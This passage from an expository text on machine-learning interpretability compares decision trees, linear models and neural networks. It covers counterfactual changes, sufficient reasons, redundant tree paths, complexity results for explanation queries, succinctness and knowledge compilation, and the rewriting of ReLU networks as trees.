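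People who have been refused tend to ask what smallest change would have reversed the result, which is harder to work out than the result itself. For a linear model with yes-or-no features, a person can list how far each possible change would move the score towards the threshold, then take the largest ones until the score crosses it. For a tree, one method is to go to every leaf with the opposite prediction, count how many of the input's features would have to change to reach it, and pick the leaf with the lowest count. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can solve the problem efficiently for both, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays efficient in every case. But even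 a tree is impractical for a person with a pencil if it has a million leaves, because they can no longer ignore nearly all of it, as they could when making a single prediction.

The explanation of a prediction may be short even when the model is large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*) count how many of a person's feature values one would have to reset to typical values to reverse a decision. If a lender refuses someone for having no credit history, and a credit history alone would have been enough for approval, the count is 1. For a logistic regression that used nearly all twenty features of a German credit dataset, the average count was below two. For a boosted-tree model of FICO's home-equity data, it was about four.

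Sun and colleagues also did the count in reverse, starting with a typical person and counting how many values they had to replace with the applicant's to get the applicant's result. On census data about income, the average was 1.95 for a linear model in which 88 per cent of the weights were zero and 2.30 for one in which hardly any were, so making the model far smaller shortened the answers very little. They conclude that if most decisions depend on a few factors, the sparsity of the whole model is "essentially irrelevant".

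That is true of the length of the explanation, but not of the work of finding or checking it. To know that one change reverses a decision, somebody has to know the margin, and for a dense linear model that means doing every multiplication. In their method, a program searches through combinations of changes, so the applicant doesn't have to do this work but has to trust its result. The count also depends on who is considered typical.

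### Interaction

A linear model makes what-if questions easy to answer because its features don't interact, meaning that the effect of one feature on the score never depends on the value of another. The model's size has little to do with this. The mortgage network from earlier is tiny, yet adding a mortgage to the application form raises the output by 1 if the credit file has no mortgage and lowers it by 1 if the file has one, so no single number can answer the what-if question for both applicants.

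The LessWrong essay *model depth as panacea and obfuscator* makes the same point about boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Its example is a model of about a hundred trees of depth three, which the essay says no human could hold in their head. If the trees are full, each prediction uses about 300 of the model's 700 or so tests. According to the essay, the main difficulty is interaction between variables. If every tree had just one test, a developer could graph each variable's effect, however many trees there were.

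Räz describes generalised additive models in similar terms. These replace each feature's weight with a curve and add up the curves' values to get the score. To find the effect of changing one feature, a person reads two points off its curve and can ignore the others. The effect depends on the feature's starting value, which it wouldn't in a linear model, but not on the rest of the application.

### Why a weight is hard to read on its own

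The formula wⱼδ gives the exact change in score if the other inputs stay the same, but often they don't. If Ana closes a credit card, she has one fewer account in good standing. She also has less credit available, so her debt ratio may rise, and the average age of her accounts changes. Her new score includes all three effects.

When features move together in the training data, their weights can become unreliable, as in Lipton's flu model, where the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to the wages of 534 people in a 1985 survey. The weight on experience is 0.035 and the weight on age is −0.031. These weights seem to imply that growing older lowers a person's pay, although older people earn more in the raw data.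 When the developers refitted the model 25 times, each time on a different four-fifths of the data, the two weights varied a great deal and in some refits swapped signs.

The data makes it clear why. In all five of the survey records that scikit-learn prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six. The averages over the whole survey fit the same equation to within a hundredth of a year. It looks as though somebody calculated experience from the other two columns. So for almost everyone,

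age − education − experience − 6 = 0

and adding any multiple of the left-hand side to the model changes the weights without changing the predictions. Adding 0.07 times it, for example, turns the weight on age from −0.031 into +0.039, the weight on experience from +0.035 into −0.035, and the weight on education from +0.055 into −0.015. In the new model, education and experience both appear to lower wages, and it predicts the same wage for nearly everybody as the old one did. Training has only the few people who don't fit the equation to go on in choosing between the two. After the developers dropped age from the model, the weight on experience became much steadier.

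The correlated weights are still informative as a group. When a year passes, a worker gains a year of both age and experience, and the two weights add up to 0.004 in both versions, so their sum gives a stable answer about a change that can happen. The age weight alone gives an unstable answer, because it describes a worker who ages a year without gaining any experience or education.

Units also make weights easy to misread. The scikit-learn page, written to warn people about misreading weights, describes the weight on age as a loss of 0.031 dollars an hour for each year. This is wrong because the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the weight means a loss of about 7 per cent for each year.

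Räz sets this kind of fragility aside because he thinks it concerns what we can learn about the world with a model, whereas he is asking whether we understand the model itself. The distinction is fair, since the fitted wage model does lower its prediction when only age increases by a year. But it doesn't help much when somebody asks a lender a what-if question, because they usually have a real change in mind. Räz notes that small changes in the training data can alter a tree too.

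### Describing the whole

A linear model's weights fully describe how it scores every possible input, but they don't make it easy to count the inputs that the model accepts. Barceló and colleagues study this counting problem for models with n yes-or-no features, which have 2ⁿ possible inputs. In a decision tree, a path that tests k different features leaves the other n−k free, so 2^(n−k) inputs end at its leaf. Adding up these numbers for all the accepting leaves gives the answer. In a linear model, a person would have to count the combinations of weights that add up to more than the threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that this problem belongs to a class that researchers believe to be even harder than the NP-complete problems.

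A regulator might ask whether an applicant's age ever changes a decision. In a linear model, it never does if the weight on age is zero, but it may also never do so when the weight isn't zero. Take a model with three yes-or-no features and the score 10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ − 5. The third feature has a weight, but it can never move the score across zero. This is easy to check with three features. For models with many features, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that probably no method can check this efficiently for every linear model, although an efficient method exists for trees.

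These results concern worst cases for computers, and Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. If a linear model's weights are small whole numbers, a program can avoid the difficulty by tabulating the possible totals. An "efficient" method for a tree still has to go through the whole tree. Even so, the results count against the idea that linear models are easier to understand than trees in every respect. A person can read a feature's effect on the score directly from a linear model, but a small tree is a better starting point for working out who gets approved.

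*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* rates models separately on complexity, on simulatability and on whether they make sense globally or only locally. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they class trees as globally interpretable. That is reasonable for the optimal trees in the study, which have a depth of at most three, but nobody should extend it to a tree of depth 20. Counting the steps for each task gives a more exact comparison. The figures for trees assume full trees, and the linear models have no centred features.

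| Model | Predict one case | Answer a what-if about one feature | Describe the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 4 | 4 tests | No work if no test flips, otherwise up to 3 more tests | Read 15 tests |
| Tree of depth 20 | 20 tests | No work if no test flips, otherwise up to 19 more tests | Read 1,048,575 tests |
| List of 1,000 rules | Up to 1,000 rules | Up to 1,000 rules | Read 1,000 rules in order |
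| Linear model with p features | p multiplications | 1 multiplication, if the score is known | Read p weights for the score; whom it accepts may be very hard to work out |
| Linear model with 50,000 word weights, for a 12-word message | Look up 12 weights | Look up 1 weight, if the score is known | Read 50,000 weights, with the same difficulty about what it accepts |
| 100 boosted trees of depth 3 | 300 tests | Rerun every tree in which a test flips | Read 700 tests and work out how the features interact |
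| Fully connected neural network | Use every weight once | Usually a new run | Read every weight and work out how the features interact |

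## Why a short path is not always a short reason

Ana's path through the loan tree includes a test of her debt ratio, although the ratio made no difference to her result. If the lender gave her the path as its explanation, she would reasonably think the ratio had affected the result.

A path through a decision tree always contains enough conditions to guarantee the prediction, but it may also contain conditions the prediction doesn't need. People who call decision trees interpretable usually assume that the path explains the prediction.

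A sufficient reason is a set of an input's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. Ana's one late payment and her six-year average account age are a sufficient reason for her approval. Her whole path and her entire application are also sufficient, so the interesting reasons are those from which no value can be removed without losing sufficiency. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) compares paths with reasons of this kind. It uses the tree's conditions instead of the applicant's exact values, so Ana's reason becomes "fewer than three late payments and an average account age of at least five years". This version is more useful because it also covers other applicants.

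A sufficient reason can be minimal in two senses. Suppose a third applicant, Dina, has five late payments, a debt ratio of 60 per cent and accounts two years old. She fails the first test, so her late payments alone are a sufficient reason for refusal. Her debt ratio and account age together are another, because she would have failed test 3 even with no late payments. Both reasons are subset-minimal, meaning that neither would remain sufficient if it lost a feature, but only the first is the smallest, because it has one feature instead of two.

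Dina's path tests none of the features in the second reason. Izza and colleagues leave out such reasons because they want to explain the path, but Dina would want to know about this one. If a lender mentioned only her late payments, it would be giving her a true reason, and the shortest one, but clearing them would not get her the loan. She would also have to lower her debt ratio or wait for her accounts to age.

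### Ten symptoms

Suppose a clinic refers any patient who has at least one of ten symptoms, and uses a decision tree that applies this rule correctly to every possible patient and never repeats a test.

1. The tree must send home a patient with no symptoms. Her path has to test all ten, because if it skipped the test for a rash, a patient with only a rash would follow the same path and go home too.
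2. Some symptom comes last on that path, after nine answers of "no". A patient who has only this symptom gives the same nine answers, then answers "yes" and gets a referral. His path has ten tests.
3. His one symptom is a sufficient reason for the referral. The other nine answers could have been anything.

Every tree for this rule has this problem, because reordering the tests only changes which symptom comes last. Izza and colleagues prove that, for any number of features m, every tree that computes the rule correctly has a path with m features where one of them is a sufficient reason for the result. Even in the smallest possible tree, a path can therefore be any number of times longer than the shortest reason.

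This happens because several reasons can apply to the same patient, but each patient follows only one path through the tree. A patient with both a cough and a rash, for example, has two separate reasons for a referral. If the tree tests for a cough first, only patients without one reach the test for a rash, so the path for a rash includes "no cough". That condition comes from the order of the tests and has no medical meaning, though a doctor reading the path might well look for one. Izza and colleagues worry that such extra conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

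A tree is free of redundancy only if each of its paths is a subset-minimal reason. The mortgage check from earlier, which flags an application when exactly one of two documents mentions a mortgage, has a tree like this. The result always depends on both documents, so every path needs both of its tests. Izza and colleagues argue that trees trained on real data are very unlikely to be free of redundancy.

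### How much redundancy real trees have

Even very small trees tend to have a path with a redundant test. Suppose a tree has two tests, on different yes-or-no features, and two possible predictions. One answer to the first test leads straight to a leaf, and the other leads to the second test, whose two leaves must give different predictions or the test would be pointless. One of those leaves therefore gives the same prediction as the first leaf. An input that reaches it would get that prediction whatever its answer to the first test, so the first test is redundant on that path.

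Izza and colleagues list 24 trees that earlier textbooks and papers used as examples, some from the first books on tree learning. All 24 have at least one redundant path, including eight trees with only two tests. The list isn't a random sample, but they also trained new trees on 67 public datasets. They used ITI, a well-known tree learner, and Interpretable AI, which is meant to produce readable trees and which they limited to a depth of six.

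| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a redundant feature (average) | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path (average) | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path (worst tree) | 89% | 98% |

These averages combine very different results. In the Interpretable AI tree for a dataset about cars, 86 per cent of the 22 paths were redundant. In the tree for a dataset of handwritten digits, none of the 61 were. The figures for inputs also cover every possible combination of feature values, including ones that no real car or person has.

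How much a reader gains from a shorter reason depends on the tree. In the Interpretable AI trees that Izza and colleagues report individually, redundant paths could on average lose between 17 and 45 per cent of their features. A path of six features is already short, and it would usually lose only one or two. The gain is much greater in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, while the subset-minimal reasons had five or six features. Some of that gap may come from repetition, since ITI trees can test the same feature several times along a path and a reason counts it once.

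Making the tree as small as possible doesn't solve the problem. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from two programs that search for the best trade-off between accuracy and size, and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards, with seven tests and eight leaves. Its longest path to a positive prediction tests five squares:

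- no X in the centre
- no X at top left
- an X at bottom right
- no X at bottom left
- an X at top right

The two squares with an X are a sufficient reason because the prediction stays positive for all eight ways of filling in the other three answers.

### Shortening a path

The tic-tac-toe tree has three leaves that predict negative. A board can reach the first only if there is no X at bottom right, and the other two only if there is no X at top right. A board with an X in both corners therefore can't reach any of the three, whatever is in the other squares.

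Izza and colleagues turn this into a general method. A program starts with all the features on the path and drops one. It then searches the tree for a leaf with a different prediction that an input could now reach. If it finds one, it puts the feature back. Otherwise, it leaves the feature out. It repeats this for each feature on the path. For one path, the work grows no faster than the number of nodes times the number of features. The Interpretable AI trees took 70 seconds each to train on average, and removing the redundancy from a whole tree took 0.06 seconds.

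The result is always subset-minimal but may not be the smallest reason, because it depends on the order in which the program drops features. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a small tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. One plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial (sideways) growth, and its path tests all four features. If the program drops fragrance first, it ends with the other three features as the reason, but if it drops the number of leaves first, it ends with just fragrance and sympodial growth.

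A sufficient reason can also be longer than it needs to be in practice, because it must hold whatever values the other features take. Those values include impossible combinations, such as an 18-year-old with a 20-year-old bank account, and a feature may stay in the reason only to rule them out. One version of the method by Izza and colleagues lets the user supply rules that exclude such combinations.

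A shorter reason is also harder to check. Ana can confirm her path by following it. To confirm that two of its features are enough, she would have to check that they rule out every refusal leaf. The loan tree has two such leaves, but a full tree of depth 20 might have half a million. A lender could avoid this trade-off by giving her both the path and the shorter reason.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having succinct explanations, people should not regard decision trees as interpretable in themselves. They think trees need explaining like other models, but that a program can explain them quickly, which is their advantage. This is convincing for a path of 40 tests, but less so for a tree of depth six, where anyone can check the path without a program, even though it is a little too long.

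### Four questions about a prediction

Whether a program can find a short reason quickly depends on the kind of model and on how short the reason has to be. Barceló and colleagues compare models by the computing time needed to answer questions about a prediction, which they call explainability queries. They use four, for models whose features are all yes-or-no:

- **Smallest change:** is there a way to reverse the prediction by changing at most k features?
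- **Smallest sufficient reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- **Checking a reason:** is this particular set of feature values sufficient?
- **Counting completions:** if some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a positive prediction?

If a lender holds Ana's late payments fixed and treats every combination of the other features as equally likely, counting the combinations that the model approves gives the probability that it would approve an applicant with Ana's late payments.

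Their answers use five complexity classes. Polynomial-time problems are those a program can solve efficiently. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly verify a "yes" given the right evidence, such as a set of changes that reverses the prediction, but nobody knows how to find that evidence quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, the evidence verifies a "no". One counterexample proves that a reason isn't sufficient, but nobody knows how to rule out counterexamples quickly in every case.

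Researchers believe the remaining two classes are even harder. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. A #P-complete problem involves counting all the solutions instead of finding one.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models with a threshold | Multilayer neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
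| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are in the hardest class on every row, which fits the common belief that they are the least interpretable. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. Finding a smallest reason is hard for trees and easy for linear models, and the reverse is true for counting.

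Smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find in a linear model because each feature has its own fixed effect on the score. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a regular income, 3 for no late payments, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having savings, with a bias of −6, and approves any score above zero. An applicant with all four has a score of 5. To find a smallest reason for the approval, a program ranks the features by how much each raises the score and adds them in that order until approval is guaranteed. Income alone is not enough, because without the other three the score would be −1, and no other single feature is enough because each adds fewer points. Income and no late payments together guarantee a score of at least 2, so they are a smallest sufficient reason.

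Features in a decision tree have no fixed effects, so they can't be ranked by effect. The input fails at least one condition on the path to each leaf with the opposite prediction, and a sufficient reason must include a feature from one of those failed conditions for every such leaf. A feature that rules out many of these leaves may still be a poor choice if two others together rule out all of them. The method of Izza and colleagues finds a sufficient reason quickly, but proving that no smaller one exists may require trying a huge number of combinations.

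Counting the inputs a model accepts is easier for a decision tree than for a linear model because a tree's paths don't overlap. A program can add up the inputs at each accepting leaf without counting any of them twice, whereas a linear model has no leaves to group its inputs. The lack of overlap is also why the tree's paths contain redundant conditions.

Counting is easier for linear models than for networks, although the table does not show the difference. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently estimate the count for a linear model to any desired accuracy, but that under standard assumptions no program can do so for networks.

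These complexity classes also don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale to prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The proof assumes that the scale's levels really differ, and it requires a limit on how many digits the weights have.

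### Millions of reasons for one prediction

As Dina's case showed, a prediction can have more than one sufficient reason, so a program that finds one may have missed others. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number of subset-minimal reasons for a single prediction can grow exponentially with the number of features, even in a shallow tree.

We can see how in a full tree with a different yes-or-no feature at every test. Suppose that, for some input, both halves of the tree would give the same prediction, as would both halves of every smaller subtree. A subset-minimal reason then takes one of two forms. It can include the root feature and a reason from the half that the input enters. Or it can leave out the root feature and include a reason from each half, so that the answer at the root doesn't matter. If each half has r reasons, the whole tree has r + r².

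A tree with one test has one reason. The number of reasons rises to 2 at depth two, 6 at depth three, 42 at depth four, 1,806 at depth five and 3,263,442 at depth six. The path in the depth-six tree is one of these reasons. It has six features, and none of the other reasons is shorter, while the longest has 32. The path therefore contains nothing redundant, but it is only one of more than three million equally true explanations.

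Real data can produce even larger numbers of sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues found an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for which their tree's prediction had 482,185,073,664. The two they print differ in many pixels. They also prove that there can be exponentially many smallest reasons, so considering only those doesn't always help.

They suggest summarising the reasons instead of listing them. A program can efficiently find which feature values appear in every reason and which appear in none. For the orchid, sympodial growth appears in both reasons, so it is necessary to the prediction. Each of the other three features appears in only one.

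There are far fewer explanations of what would have to change to reverse the prediction. In a tree, each leaf with the opposite prediction gives at most one minimal set of changes, so a program can list them all in polynomial time. The orchid has three such sets: changing the growth pattern, changing both fragrance and the number of leaves, or changing both fragrance and the size of the flowers. A sufficient reason always includes at least one feature from each set. If it missed a set, making those changes would reverse the prediction even though every feature in the reason stayed the same.

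The difference in numbers matters to an applicant because a lender choosing from three million true reasons could leave out the one that raises awkward questions. A complete list of minimal changes makes that harder.

### One applicant or all of them

These questions are about a single input. Bassan and colleagues ask similar questions about whole models and find that explaining one prediction isn't always easier than explaining the whole model.

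A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every possible input. For the loan tree, this set consists of late payments, debt ratio and account age. The number of accounts in good standing never affects the result, so it can be left out.

A single prediction can have millions of subset-minimal reasons, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one subset-minimal global reason. It consists of the features that can change the prediction for at least one input. A program can therefore find it by testing each feature separately, without searching through combinations of features.

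For a decision tree, finding the smallest set of features that determines the prediction for every input takes polynomial time, although finding the smallest reason for one input is NP-complete. To test whether a set of features is sufficient for every input, a program compares every pair of leaves with opposite predictions. If the paths to any such pair don't conflict on any feature in the set, two inputs could share the same values for those features and still get different predictions, so the set is not sufficient.

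The opposite is true of linear models. For one input, a program can rank the features as before. The global problem is coNP-complete because it requires checking whether a feature with a small weight ever changes a decision, and there is probably no efficient way to do that. This also makes checking a proposed reason coNP-complete for the whole model, though it is easy for one input.

As with trees, the smallest global reason for a neural network is easier to find than the smallest local one, though both are hard. Bassan and colleagues also observe that hidden layers make it harder to find or check a reason for one input, but that the global versions of these problems are in the same complexity class for a network as for a linear model. On these problems, a linear model therefore has an advantage over a network only for local reasons.

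A reason that is easier to find may still be longer. Under the ten-symptom rule, a single symptom explains one patient's referral, but the global reason contains all ten symptoms.

### Computer time and human effort

All these results concern how a computer's running time grows in the worst case, which may have little to do with how hard a model is for a person. Finding the smallest reason in a tree is NP-complete, but Ana could find hers by trying all eight subsets of the loan tree's three features. The global problem for trees can be solved in polynomial time, but a full tree of depth 20 could have about 275 billion pairs of leaves with opposite predictions.

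Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They say they are studying how far a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about a subjective concept. They list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for the features that make a model hard to interpret in practice. They also acknowledge that the ranking depends on which questions they choose, as the split between trees and linear models shows.

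That is a fair reply, but it means that "more interpretable" in their sense describes what software can do. This is still useful to know, because a lender can't promise every applicant an exact answer to a question that has no efficient method. Even when an efficient method exists, the answer it produces may be unreadable.

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 1, and approves anyone with more than 5,000 "yes" answers. A program can find the smallest sufficient reason for an approval almost instantly, but that reason contains 5,001 features. In a decision tree, the smallest sufficient reason may take far longer to find, but it can never have more features than the path the input follows.

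## Expressiveness and the length of a model

A decision tree can make the same decision about every applicant as the linear model with 10,000 equal weights, but the tree would be too large to print because the number of leaves it would need has more than 3,000 digits.

Expressiveness is the range of functions that a class of models can represent. Succinctness is how compactly the class can represent a given function. Trees can represent this rule, but not succinctly.

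Decision trees can represent every function of yes-or-no features. A full tree that tests every feature has a separate leaf for each possible input, and each leaf can hold any prediction. Linear models with a threshold are less expressive. Two yes-or-no features allow 16 functions with a yes-or-no output, and a linear model can represent 14 of them. The exceptions are the function that outputs yes when exactly one feature is yes, and the function that outputs yes when both features have the same value.

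Neural networks can represent everything that trees can. Barceló and colleagues prove this by turning logic circuits into networks, one gate at a time. A NOT gate becomes the unit ReLU(1 − x). An AND gate with n inputs becomes ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), which is 1 if every input is 1 and otherwise 0. Converting a whole circuit takes polynomial time.

Expressiveness is a poor guide to whether a person can simulate a model, because the person has to work through the representation they are given, however long it is. Simulatability also depends on the procedure the person is allowed to use. Following a decision tree only requires remembering one's place in it, but a person with a pencil can also keep a count, which is enough to compute some functions.

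### Majority

Suppose a clinic refers every patient who has at least five of nine symptoms. This rule is an example of the majority function, which outputs "yes" when more than half of an odd number n of yes-or-no features are "yes". A linear model can represent this function with just a weight of 1 on each feature and a bias of −n/2.

To find how many leaves a tree needs, let m = (n + 1)/2, the smallest number of symptoms that makes a majority.

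1. A path that ends in a referral must contain at least m "yes" answers. If it had fewer, a patient could follow it without having any of the untested symptoms, and the tree would wrongly refer them.
2. Now take the patients with exactly m symptoms. Each one's path must contain all m of their symptoms, so no two of them can share a leaf. There are C(n, m) of these patients, the number of ways to choose m symptoms from n, so the tree has at least C(n, m) referral leaves.
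3. The same argument about "no" answers gives at least C(n, m) leaves that send a patient home.
4. The total is 2C(n, m), which equals C(n + 1, m).

A tree that goes through the symptoms in a fixed order, and stops at the mth "yes" or the mth "no", is as small as possible. It has C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) leaves, which is 6 for three symptoms, 252 for nine and 705,432 for twenty-one.

At fifty tests to a page, the tree for nine symptoms takes about five pages and the tree for twenty-one takes about 14,000. A single prediction is easy with either model. In the larger tree it takes between 11 and 21 tests, about as much work as counting symptoms. But a doctor who has only the tree may use it for years without noticing that its predictions depend only on the number of symptoms.

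### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 if the number of "yes" features is odd. A hallway light with several switches works like this, since flipping any switch changes whether the light is on. The mortgage check is the parity of two features.

No linear model with a threshold can compute parity. If one could compute it for twenty features, we could fix eighteen of them at "no", and the result would be a linear model that performs the mortgage check on the other two, which is impossible.

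A decision tree can compute whether the number of "yes" features is odd or even, but every path has to test every feature. If a path skipped one, two inputs that differ only in that feature would reach the same leaf and get the same answer, although one has an odd number of "yes" features and the other an even number. Each input therefore needs its own leaf, so a tree for n features has 2ⁿ leaves. With twenty features, the tree has depth 20 and fills almost 21,000 pages.

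A person can work out the output without the tree by starting at "even", going through the features, and switching between "even" and "odd" at every "yes". This takes twenty steps, the same number as a path through the tree. Somebody who knows the rule can also answer what-if questions at once, because changing any one feature reverses the output and changing any two leaves it the same. However, a short rule for the whole model doesn't guarantee short explanations of single predictions, since the only sufficient reason for any output here is the entire input.

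The tree is so much longer than the rule because a tree's branches never rejoin. After ten tests, a reader could be in any of 1,024 places, one for each sequence of answers, although what follows depends only on whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even. A developer can merge identical subtrees, which produces a binary decision diagram. For the parity of twenty features, the diagram has one test of the first feature and two of each later one, or 39 tests instead of 1,048,575. For the majority of twenty-one features, it has 121 tests, one for each combination of up to ten "yes" and up to ten "no" answers so far.

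Merging doesn't change the number of tests per prediction. A program can still answer some questions about the model efficiently, because the methods that Barceló and colleagues give for decision trees also work for diagrams in which no path tests a feature twice.

### Address lookup

An office has 1,024 pigeonholes, each holding a slip marked "yes" or "no", and a ten-bit number identifies the slip to read. The input has 1,034 features, consisting of ten address bits and 1,024 data bits, one for each slip. The output is the data bit at the given address.

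A tree can test the ten address bits first, which takes 1,023 test nodes and leads to 1,024 branches. Each branch then tests the one data bit that matters. The whole tree has 2,047 test nodes, and each prediction passes through 11 of them.

No linear model with a threshold can do this. Let A and B be two pigeonholes whose addresses differ in one bit, and let all the other features stay fixed.

| Address | Slip in A | Slip in B | Correct output |
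|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| A | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no |

In the first two rows, the address is A once and B once, and each slip has "yes" on it once. The same is true of the last two rows. A linear score adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so the first two scores must have the same total as the last two. But the first two scores must both be above zero and neither of the last two can be, so no linear score fits all four rows.

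For a person, the rule is one sentence: read the ten bits as a number and report the slip in that pigeonhole.

### The number of nodes and the length of a description

| Function | Tests in a tree | Tests if identical subtrees merge | Linear model | A person's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 21 features | 705,431 | 121 | 21 equal weights | Count the "yes" answers |
| Parity of 20 features | 1,048,575 | 39 | None exists | Keep one running bit |
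| Lookup with 10 address bits | 2,047 | 2,047 | None exists | Read a number, then one slip |

Whether a tree or a linear model is simpler depends on the function. For majority, a linear model is far shorter than a tree. Of the two, only a tree can represent address lookup. No linear model can represent parity, and a tree that represents it is enormous.

The number of nodes is also a poor guide to how long a description has to be. Each of the three functions can be described in a sentence, but most trees of the same size have no short description. For example, a full tree of depth 20 in which every path tests the same twenty features in the same order has 1,048,576 leaves. Each leaf can predict "yes" or "no", so there are 2^1,048,576 such trees, each representing a different function. No language has enough short descriptions for all of them. Fewer than one tree in a thousand has a description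 more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its leaves' predictions. At eight bits per character, that list would have about 131,000 characters, the length of a novella.

Trained trees presumably fall somewhere in between, since they come from data with some pattern in it. But a person who is given a tree isn't also given its shortest description. The first eight leaves of the parity tree are even, odd, odd, even, odd, even, even, odd, and a reader could go through many pages of such leaves without seeing the rule. A lender that knows its tree only counts something would help applicants more by telling them so than by publishing the tree.

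### The knowledge compilation map

Knowledge compilation, a branch of automated reasoning, offers a general theory of these comparisons. A program spends a lot of computing time once, translating a set of logical statements into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen such forms, called languages. It ranks them by succinctness and records which questions a program can answer, and which operations it can perform, such as combining two formulas, in polynomial time.

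The size of a formula here is the number of connections in its graph. Language L₁ is at least as succinct as language L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every formula of size s in L₂ has an equivalent in L₁ of size at most p(s). This equivalent must exist, but there need not be a quick way to find it.

Trees and linear models cannot be ranked by this definition, because the trees for majority grow faster than any polynomial in n, and no linear model of any size can compute address lookup. Binary decision diagrams are strictly more succinct than trees, because every tree is also a diagram, but no tree of comparable size is equivalent to the parity diagram.

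One of the least succinct languages on Darwiche and Marquis's map is a plain list of all the inputs that a model accepts. If a model accepts an input whenever most of its twenty-one yes-or-no features are present, the list has 1,048,576 entries. A program can use such a list to efficiently answer all eight of the questions that Darwiche and Marquis consider, including how many inputs the model accepts and whether it always agrees with another model. Unrestricted logical formulas are the most succinct language, but no program can efficiently answer any of the eight questions for every formula unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently.

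Some kinds of model are a useful compromise between being short and being easy to check. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's new model ever decides differently from the old one. If both models are decision diagrams whose paths test features in a consistent order, a program can check this efficiently. Diagrams whose paths may use different orders can be much shorter, but Darwiche and Marquis knew of no efficient method guaranteed to give the right answer for them.

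However, a more succinct language doesn't always support fewer questions. Darwiche and Marquis describe a more flexible kind of formula that is strictly more succinct than those free-order diagrams and, as far as they could tell, supports the same questions. They advise system designers to decide which questions and operations they need, then choose the most succinct language that supports them all. Their advice is close to asking whether a disclosure is accessible for a task, except that the reader is a program.

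"A Knowledge Compilation Map" distinguishes representation languages, which people can read and write with some ease, from target languages, which only have to let a program answer questions easily. It notes that the most powerful target languages are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. But it gives no formal account of what makes a language readable, so we can't use it to judge how accessible a model is to Ana.

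Researchers have since extended this approach to machine-learning models. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) shows where models that classify an input by its most similar stored example belong on the map. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to translate networks with yes-or-no inputs and on-or-off units into a kind of decision diagram. With this translation, a program could analyse how robust networks that classify handwritten digits were to changes in the image, without anyone having to read the diagrams.

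### Rewriting a neural network as a tree

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) argues that any neural network can be turned into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. If a small decision tree is easy to follow, this conversion sounds like a way to make a network easy to follow too.

The method treats a ReLU unit as on when its weighted sum is positive and off when its output is zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is just a linear formula. The mortgage network has the units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Written as a tree, it becomes:

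1. Is x₁ + x₂ above 0? If no, both units are off and the output is 0. If yes, go to test 2.
2. Is x₁ + x₂ above 1? If no, only h₁ is on and the output is x₁ + x₂. If yes, both are on and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂.

Larger networks work the same way, with one test for each unit. A test in the second layer can use the original features, because once the first-layer tests are answered, each first-layer unit contributes either zero or a known weighted sum of those features. The weights in the second-layer test depend on the earlier answers, so they differ between branches. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ patterns of on and off, and so at most 2ᵏ linear pieces. The mortgage network has three pieces instead of four, since h₂ can't be on while h₁ is off.

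*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. Aytekin's claim also covers other activation functions, but he notes that a smooth one has infinitely many linear pieces, so the tree becomes infinitely wide even for a single unit.

For a tiny network, the rewriting can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with one input and four hidden units to compute x². Its tree had 16 leaves, but many were unreachable because their tests contradicted one another, and removing those left five:

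| Input | Network's formula |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

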